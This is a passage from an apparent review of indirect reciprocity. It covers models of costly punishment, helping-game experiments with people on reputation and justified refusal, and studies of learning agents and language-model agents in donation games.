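### Paying to punish

In the models so far, donors punish by withholding help, which saves them c. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2009), a donor can help, refuse to help, or impose a separate punishment that costs the donor α and the recipient β. Assessment is public, with an error of μ.

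A donor can help, refuse or punish a recipient who is either good or bad, which makes six situations. Observers can judge the donor good or bad in each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 norms. Ohtsuki and colleagues tested all nine action rules under each norm. Only two rules that help good recipients can be evolutionarily stable, one that refuses to help bad recipients and one that punishes them.

Costly punishment brings back the original second-order free rider, who refuses to help bad recipients but doesn't punish them. Reputation can keep this player out. Under norms that support punishment, observers give a bad reputation to any donor who refuses to help, whoever the recipient is. A player with a bad reputation loses the benefit b and also suffers the punishment β. Ohtsuki and colleagues use an example with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. If μ = 0.02, refusing instead of punishing saves α = 0.5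 but lowers the chance of a good reputation by 0.96, which is worth 0.96 × (b + β) = 3.84.

If donors lose less by punishing than by helping, observers must also give a bad reputation to donors who punish good recipients. Otherwise donors could keep their good reputations and lose less by punishing everyone.

Ohtsuki and colleagues measure accuracy by q = 1 − 2μ, which is 1 when observers never make mistakes and 0 when they assign reputations at random. Refusing to help bad recipients is stable if q > c/b. Punishing them is stable if q(b + β) is greater than both c and α. Because punishment is the larger threat, it can sustain cooperation when observers are too inaccurate for refusal to work.

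But stability doesn't make punishment worthwhile. Both action rules produce the same share of good players, 1 − μ, and the same amount of help. Punishment adds a loss of α + β every time a donor meets a bad recipient, so the average payoff falls from (1 − μ)(b − c) to

(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β).

With μ = 0.02, the population in the example earns 0.93 if it punishes and 0.98 if it only refuses. Refusing is always better when it is stable. Punishment can be better only when q is too low for refusal to work, but at such low q many people have bad reputations by mistake, and punishing them lowers payoffs considerably.

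In the example, refusal is stable if q is above 1/2. Punishment is stable if q is above 1/4, but the population earns more by punishing than by defecting only if q is above 3/7. Paid punishment is therefore the best option only when q is between 3/7 and 1/2, that is, when observers get between 25 and 29 per cent of reputations wrong. This range disappears if β rises to 2.5.

Ohtsuki and colleagues find that a population can remain stuck in a stable but inefficient state, so they don't conclude that punishment will always disappear. In another simulation, one group had a norm supporting refusal and another had a norm supporting punishment. People could move to the group with the higher payoff and adopt its norm, and the more efficient norm quickly won.

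Their analysis assumes that observers think well of punishers under some norms. Ozaki and Ihara write in *Coevolution of Third-Party Punishment and Punishment Reputation Dependency* that it is unclear under what circumstances a norm favoring punishers becomes established.

### When defectors are hard to catch

In Ohtsuki and colleagues' model, observers are equally likely to mistake a good donor for a bad one and a bad donor for a good one. Real defectors have a reason to hide what they do, which makes the second mistake more likely. Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, adds this asymmetry to the model. Observers recognize a refusal with probability ξ and otherwise mistake it for help. They always recognize help and punishment, but still assign the wrong reputation with probability μ.

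Refusing bad recipients is now stable only if qξb > c. Punishing them is stable if qξ(b + β) > c and q(b + β) > α. The average payoffs are the same as before. With the same costs and benefits and μ = 0.02, refusal is stable if observers catch more than 52 per cent of defections, and punishment if they catch more than 26 per cent. Between these two values, a population that punishes earns 0.93, while one that can only refuse ends up defecting and earns nothing.

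If observers catch 30 per cent of defections, a defector has a good reputation about 70 per cent of the time. Among players who refuse to help bad recipients but don't punish them, it earns 1.40 to their 0.98, so it invades. Among players who punish, it earns 0.71 to their 0.93, because donors punish it nearly a third of the time when it is the recipient. The punishment is severe enough to deter it even though most of its defections go unnoticed.

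Overlooking a defection never gives an honest player a bad reputation, so in a population of honest players only one recipient in fifty is bad. Low detection therefore does not make punishment costly for the population in the way that random mistakes do. Murase concludes that costly punishment is the best option under a much wider range of conditions when defections are hard to detect but reputations are otherwise accurate.

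Hidden refusals also affect which norms work best. Among norms that rely on refusal, Murase finds that one similar to Simple Standing supports the most cooperation. Under Stern Judging, a donor who justifiably refuses a bad recipient gets a bad reputation if observers mistake the refusal for help. If observers detect 60 per cent of refusals, 96.8 per cent of players have good reputations under Stern Judging, compared with 98 per cent under the norm similar to Simple Standing. Among norms that rely on costly punishment, the one that is stable under the widest range of conditions resembles Stern Judging, since any act other than the prescribed one earns a bad reputation. This strictness does less harm because observers in Murase's model don't mistake punishment for help.

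Kim and Murase compared these results with reputation fading, in which the recipient's reputation is sometimes unknown to the donor and the observers. Full cooperation then requires donors to help recipients whose reputations are unknown. Let q_f be the probability that a reputation is known. Helping everyone except recipients known to be bad is stable when q_f b > c, the familiar threshold. Punishing those recipients, instead of only refusing to help them, is stable when q_f(b + β) exceeds both c and α.

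The next table again uses b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. Each row has one source of inaccuracy and almost no other mistakes. Accuracy means q in the first row, the chance of catching a refusal in the second, and the chance that a reputation is known in the third.

| What goes wrong | Refusal is stable if accuracy is above | Punishment is stable if accuracy is above | Payoff with punishment at an accuracy of 0.4 |
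|---|---|---|---|
| Observers assign reputations at random | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Observers mistake a refusal for help | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The recipient's reputation is unknown | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

At an accuracy of 0.4, everyone defects and earns 0 if punishment isn't possible. Punishment makes cooperation stable in all three cases, but when reputations are random it leaves people slightly worse off than if everyone defected. In the other two cases, they do as well as they would with perfect information.

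Kim and Murase find that costly punishment is also counterproductive when donors often fail to help by accident, because honest people then get bad reputations and others punish them. When observers miss some acts and reputations stay unchanged, punishment isn't needed, since the conditions for cooperation don't change. In the successful arrangement, donors give people with unknown reputations the benefit of the doubt and punish only those known to be bad, which Kim and Murase compare to the legal principle "innocent until proven guilty".

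All of these results assume that everyone shares the same opinions. Murase suggests that costly punishment may be especially useful under private assessment, where it could help observers distinguish people who punish defectors from people who don't help. Refusing to help looks the same whether or not it is meant as punishment, but observers can see a punisher give up some of their own payoff.

Costly punishment can't solve the problem if opinions are statistically independent. Alice still can't infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own, so the same act gives her the highest payoff with every recipient, even if that act is now punishment. If Alice and Charlie partly agree about Bob, this argument no longer applies, and costly punishment could work as Murase suggests.

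## What people and learning agents do in helping experiments

In the models, conditional cooperators can avoid being displaced by unconditional ones only if observers excuse them for refusing to help defectors. Researchers have tested whether real people excuse such refusals, often with a "helping game", the donation game played for small sums of money.

### How people judge a justified refusal

In *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) tested whether people judge others by image scoring or by standing. Earlier experiments had shown that donors favor recipients who have helped others, but those results fit both rules, as Milinski later explained in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. The rules differ only in how they judge donors who refuse someone in bad standing, so each group included a "NO-player" secretly instructed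 to refuse. In one condition, donors saw only a recipient's own past decisions. In the other, they also saw the past decisions of the people that recipient had helped or refused, so they could tell whether a refusal was justified.

*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reviews this literature and reports that the extra information made no difference. Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing demands more memory and attention than people can spare. The players had to keep track of other people's decisions while making their own, so the result may reflect that burden more than what people think of a justified refusal.

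Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, removed the burden by asking only for opinions. They ran three experiments, each with 200 different people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift, and in another, someone asks a neighbor for personal advice. The third describes a donation game in which the recipient had donated in all of the last five rounds or in none. Participants rated how reliable, likeable and sympathetic the donor was, for a total between 3 and 15 with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median totals, calculated from the regression results.

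| What the donor does | Night shift | Personal advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The median rating of a justified refusal was exactly the midpoint of the scale in all three experiments. The ratings clustered in the middle, and in the night-shift story half of them lay between 9 and 11. If some participants had used image scoring and others Simple Standing, the ratings would have formed two peaks.

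Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that people withhold judgement and leave the donor's reputation as it was. That would match L1, a leading-eight norm that sustains cooperation in Okada's model of private assessment. But the participants knew nothing about the donor's past, so they had no earlier opinion to keep. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that a middling rating could also mean "don't know".

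A neutral rating may not be enough to protect conditional cooperators. In the earlier public-assessment example, with b three times c, observers had to excuse about 65 per cent of justified refusals to keep conditional cooperation stable. In the two everyday stories, the median rating for a justified refusal is halfway between the median for an unjustified refusal and the median for helping the same bad recipient. In the donation game, it is a third of the way from the first to the second. This comparison is rough because a rating isn't a probability of getting help. If people excused half of all justified refusals, conditional cooperation would be stable only when b is below about 2.1 times c, and if they excused a third, only below about 1.6 times c.

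Fujimoto and Ohtsuki also wanted experimenters to study whether people approve of helping someone with a bad reputation. The ratings show that these participants did, almost as much as they approved of helping someone with a good one. Stern Judging condemns helping someone with a bad reputation, so it describes these participants poorly. An unconditional cooperator would have kept a good reputation among them.

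Tateishi and Imada used a similar donation-game scenario with 604 participants in Japan to test whether people save effort by considering the recipient's record only within their own group. The researchers assigned participants to a "Klee" or "Kandinsky" group based on their choices between the two artists' paintings. Each participant then rated 16 donors from 0 to 100. The donors differed in their group, their recipient's group and record, and whether they had donated.

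Raters scored donors who refused a good recipient about 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one. They scored donors who helped a good recipient about 4 points higher than donors who helped a bad one. The gap for helping was about 6 points larger when donor and recipient both belonged to the rater's group than when both belonged to the other group. Group membership made no detectable difference for refusals. Tateishi and Imada found only partial support for their idea, because people considered the recipient's record in both groups.

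Tateishi and Imada also asked participants whether they would donate to each donor themselves. The odds of a yes were about three times higher for a donor who had refused a good recipient than for one who had refused a bad recipient, although participants had rated the first donor much lower. The researchers suggest that participants may have disliked recipients who had donated five times in a row for being too altruistic, but say they have no clear explanation. No money depended on the answers, but the result is still a reason not to treat ratings as a substitute for decisions to help.

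### Looking up the recipient's recipient

In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) studied decisions that did affect people's earnings. The 160 participants played in groups of 10 for 100 rounds, with random, anonymous partners. Helping cost the donor 200 points and gave the recipient 250, so the benefit was only 1.25 times the cost. Donors always saw the recipient's last three decisions. In six groups, they could also see, for one of those decisions, what the recipient had known at the time about the person they helped or refused. This information was free in those groups, cost 5 points in six others, and was unavailable in the remaining four.

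Donors who could request extra information did so in roughly a third of their decisions. Refusals were the subject of 62.5 per cent of the free requests and 87.5 per cent of the paid ones. Donors asked most often when the recipient's record was mixed, which suggests that they used the information to break ties.

In Swakman and colleagues' statistical model, when donors checked the record of someone a recipient had refused, the odds that they helped the recipient were about 16 times higher if that record showed no recent acts of help than if it was perfect. When they checked the record of someone the recipient had helped, the odds differed less than threefold between the same two cases. Donors who checked therefore behaved more like followers of standing than of Stern Judging.

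Swakman and colleagues classified 131 of the 160 participants by their individual decisions. People in the largest class responded only to the recipient's own record. They helped 4 per cent of recipients who had refused three times and 81 per cent of those who had helped three times. A substantial minority also responded to the context of the recipient's past decisions. All but one of them responded to the context of refusals, and the other responded to the context of help.

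Because donors chose when to look, the experiment can't show how those who didn't look would have reacted to the same information. Participants helped 60 per cent of the time when the information was free, 51 per cent when they had to pay for it and 48 per cent when they couldn't get it, but with so few groups these differences were not statistically significant.

Results from other experiments are just as mixed. Tateishi and Imada describe one by Ule and colleagues, in which donors could help, do nothing or pay to punish, and could buy information about the people the recipient had dealt with as a donor. Conditional helpers who used only the recipient's own record were about twice as common as those who used both kinds of information. In an experiment by Bolton and colleagues, cooperation was highest when donors could see both kinds of information. Donors gave more help to people who had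 refused bad recipients than to people who had refused good ones.

### Rewarding others or protecting one's own score

When a donor helps someone with a good record, the donor also improves its own record, so an observer can't tell whether the donor wanted to reward the recipient or to attract help later. Seinen and Schram (2006) faced this problem in *Social status and group norms*. In their repeated helping game, donors saw a score based on the recipient's last six decisions. Many donors helped according to that score, but a substantial number also considered their own.

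Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives. Eighty students in Zurich played in five sessions, each with 16 people and 80 rounds. Helping cost 6 points and gave the recipient 15. At any time, half of the players had a public score, which showed donors how often that player had helped in their last five turns. The other half had a private score that donors never saw, and the two halves switched midway through the session. Donors with a private score could not gain a reputation by helping, so if they favored recipients with good scores, they were not doing it to attract help.

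| | Recipient's score is public | Recipient's score is private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score is public | 74% helped | 69% helped |
| Donor's score is private | 37% helped | 32% helped |

Donors responded to the recipient's reputation and also tried to build their own. Donors with private scores helped more when the recipient's score was higher, which Engelmann and Fischbacher call "pure indirect reciprocity". But donors helped about twice as often when their own score was public. They were also less sensitive to the recipient's score, because a donor who needs a good score has a reason to help almost anybody.

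Many players managed their scores. A public score of 4 out of 5 was both the most common and the most profitable. Players with that score earned a net 2.42 points per round, compared with 1.92 for a perfect score and nothing for a score of 0. Players below 4 helped more often and players above 4 helped less, much as Leimar and Hammerstein's own-score player would. The most common private score was 0.

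Engelmann and Fischbacher also compared each person's behavior in the two halves of the session. Of the 80 participants, 43 at least doubled their rate of helping when their score was public, and 20 of these helped only then. Eight of the 20 still favored recipients with good scores. The other 12, or 15 per cent of all participants, fit Leimar and Hammerstein's description of a player who helps only to look good.

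Players who managed their own scores closely and ignored those of others earned 1.23 times the average for their session. Players who rewarded good recipients without much regard for their own score earned 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher argue that in an evolutionary process the first type would quickly drive out the others and undermine cooperation. They add that information about the recipient's past recipients might prevent this, since it would let donors distinguish punishment from ordinary selfishness, which they could not do in this game.

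The experiment could not test the argument about evolution, because no player was replaced by a more successful one or copied one. The earnings apply only to the mixture of people who took part. Managing one's score is profitable when about half of the others reward good scores, and it would be less profitable if fewer did. To test evolutionary stability, researchers would have to start with a population that nearly all follows one strategy, introduce a few players with another, and repeat this for every plausible rival. Student volunteers arrive with a mixture of strategies and leave after an hour or so. Some of the payoff differences that matter in theory, such as the one between random cooperators and the residents of a mixed population, are also far too small to detect this way.

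Another complication in short games is that players know when they will end. Helping in Engelmann and Fischbacher's game fell in the last two rounds, mainly because the people who had been managing their scores stopped doing so. Swakman and colleagues saw a similar drop in the final rounds, even in the groups with free information.

### How many people help everyone

Few experimenters have counted the people who help regardless of reputation. The estimates that exist vary widely.

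| Experiment | Benefit divided by cost | What counts as helping everyone | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 5 | stating that one would help whatever the recipient's record | 27% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 2.5 | the same | 30% |
| Swakman and colleagues | 1.25 | helping more than 90% of the time, with no detectable response to reputations | "relatively rare" |
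| Engelmann and Fischbacher | 2.5 | no count, but such a player would help equally often with a public and a private score | at most 20% |

Engelmann and Fischbacher found that 80 per cent of participants helped more when their score was public, which someone who always helps would not do. At most 20 per cent could therefore be people who always help, and that group also includes people who seldom helped at all.

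Differences in method probably explain much of the variation. Gaudeul and colleagues collected complete plans, while Swakman and colleagues inferred strategies from about 50 decisions per person and looked for unconditional helpers only after testing for every kind of conditional behavior. The benefit of helping relative to its cost was also much lower in Swakman's game. Because b was only 1.25 times c, few people may have wanted to help everybody.

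All of these figures are well below the 64 per cent in the Simple Standing mixture when b is three times c. Gaudeul and colleagues' own model predicts 1 to 26 per cent at that ratio, which is closer to what they observed. Neither comparison is a strict test, because participants had no time to settle into the long-run proportions that the models describe.

### Tying help to contributions

In Panchanathan and Boyd's model, whether people receive help depends on whether they contribute to a common good, and experimenters can build the same link into a game. Without a link like this, contributions tend to collapse. In an example from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, four players can each put one euro into a pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. If everyone contributes, each player makes a profit of one euro. If one player keeps the euro, that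 player makes 1.50 euros and the other three make 50 cents each. Milinski says people start out cooperating but always stop contributing within a few rounds.

Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) report in *Strategic investment in reputation* that contributions to a common good can stay high if people also play another game in which a good reputation attracts help. In their own experiment, people changed how they played the common-good game to suit the circumstances, which fits the title's idea that contributing is partly an investment in reputation.

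These results support the basic idea of the model but don't test its weak point. Shunners and Cooperating-Reciprocators act alike as long as everybody contributes, so an experimenter can't tell from high contributions which kind of player is present, or whether the Shunners are slowly disappearing. A planted non-contributor who helped everyone in the second game would distinguish them, since only Shunners would refuse to help that player.

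Reputation has worked less well when it applies only within the group game. In *Groups and scores*, Duca and Nax (2018) had people play a prisoner's dilemma in groups and tried several ways of scoring them on their contributions. Cooperation declined steadily under every scoring method, even though scoring often sustains cooperation in two-player experiments.

Part of the difficulty may be that withholding a contribution penalizes the whole group, including members with good records. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* analyses this problem with three players, each of whom can pay into a pool that grows and is shared equally. The most robust norms follow a principle the paper calls "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player in good standing contributes if both others are good and withholds if one is bad, and observers must approve of both choices. Scores based only on contributions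 would count the second choice against the player. But earlier theoretical work found that an equally strict strategy can sustain cooperation in three-player games under image scoring, so the scoring dilemma may not fully explain Duca and Nax's result.

Tateishi and Imada's study doesn't settle Schnell and Muthukrishna's problem of loyalty to a local group. Participants belonged to one of two groups and rated donors about 4 points higher when donor and recipient were both from the participant's own group. But the study included no common good, so it doesn't show whether people would reward someone who contributed to the wider population at the expense of their own group.

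### Agents that learn by trial and error

Simulated agents can play for far longer than people, and researchers can control exactly what they are able to learn. Limits on learning can determine whether agents become conditional or unconditional helpers. In the image-scoring simulation in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents went from refusing everyone to helping only good recipients. But the researchers had set the agents to always refuse bad recipients and let them learn only how to treat good ones, so they couldn't become unconditional cooperators.

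Another part of the same study does let unconditional helping compete, in a direct reciprocity setting where each agent learns to choose among whole strategies. Agents moved from constant defection to copying their partner's last move, and then to a more forgiving version of this. After that, they cycled through strategies that included unconditional cooperation. Cooperation stayed close to complete throughout this cycle, unlike in Nowak and Sigmund's cycles.

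Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, put a single learner among agents whose rules never change, so the learner is in the position of a rare mutant looking for its best response. Lin and colleagues note that in most standard reputation models the best response is either to help everyone or to refuse everyone. They therefore built situations in which the best response depends on the recipient's reputation, including one with two opponents who use Stern Judging.

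Standard learning methods failed in these situations. They learned to treat every recipient the same way, and in the hardest setting two of them ended up giving almost nothing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to how indirectly rewards arrive. An act changes what one agent thinks of the learner, which changes what others later do, and ordinary trial and error can't easily trace the later reward to the act that earned it. Their own method calculates these effects explicitly, using a model of the other agents that the learner builds from its observations. It learned to discriminate between recipients and reached 99 per cent of the payoff available under full cooperation.

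That figure fell to 79 per cent when each pair of agents could meet only once, so direct reciprocity had provided some of the benefit. The results show that an agent may fail to become a conditional cooperator simply because conditional behavior is hard to learn, even when it would benefit the agent. Since the other agents never change, the results don't show whether a population of such learners would keep out free riders.

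### Language models

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had agents based on eight language models play a donation game in which no pair met twice. They instructed each agent to pursue its own long-term payoff. In one version, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor afterward, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The table gives the share of turns on which donors helped when the game had no fixed end, averaged over five runs.

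| Language model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Gossip increased helping for every model. Zhu and colleagues also tested a game with a known last round, in which a self-interested player never gains in the long run by helping. The models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to help there, with or without gossip, while some of the chat models still helped at high rates. GPT-4o mini also helped 36 per cent of the time without gossip, when donors had no reputation to gain. These chat models come closest to unconditional cooperators, though the test shows only that they helped when it didn't benefit them.

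To see whether agents would also withhold help, Zhu and colleagues added a player who always refused and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less as negative reports accumulated, so they were discriminating to some extent. The experiment had no player who always helped, so it leaves open whether the agents would criticize someone for helping a known defector, or whether a player who always helped would earn more than they did. In a group where everyone helps, as with DeepSeek's reasoning mode, conditional and unconditional cooperators behave the same way.

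The judgments that language models make can be studied separately from how they play. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) do this in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, using a population model that treats unconditional cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators as separate strategies and has everyone who isn't playing observe each act. In such a model, the judgment of a donor who helps a bad recipient directly affects how well unconditional cooperators do.

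*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* describes a test of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges in its three-player game. The researchers told each model everyone's reputations, asked it to approve or disapprove of a player's choice, and repeated each question 50 times. They called the choices "X" and "Y" so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't influence the answers. When given only the basic facts, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, much like Image Scoring.

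When the prompt summarized the common features of the leading eight norms, or explained that the aim was to sustain cooperation and resist free riders, both models became less likely to approve of helping bad players and more likely to excuse players who withheld help, especially when both of the other players were bad. When only one of the others was bad, the models still excused a good player for withholding help in only a minority of cases.
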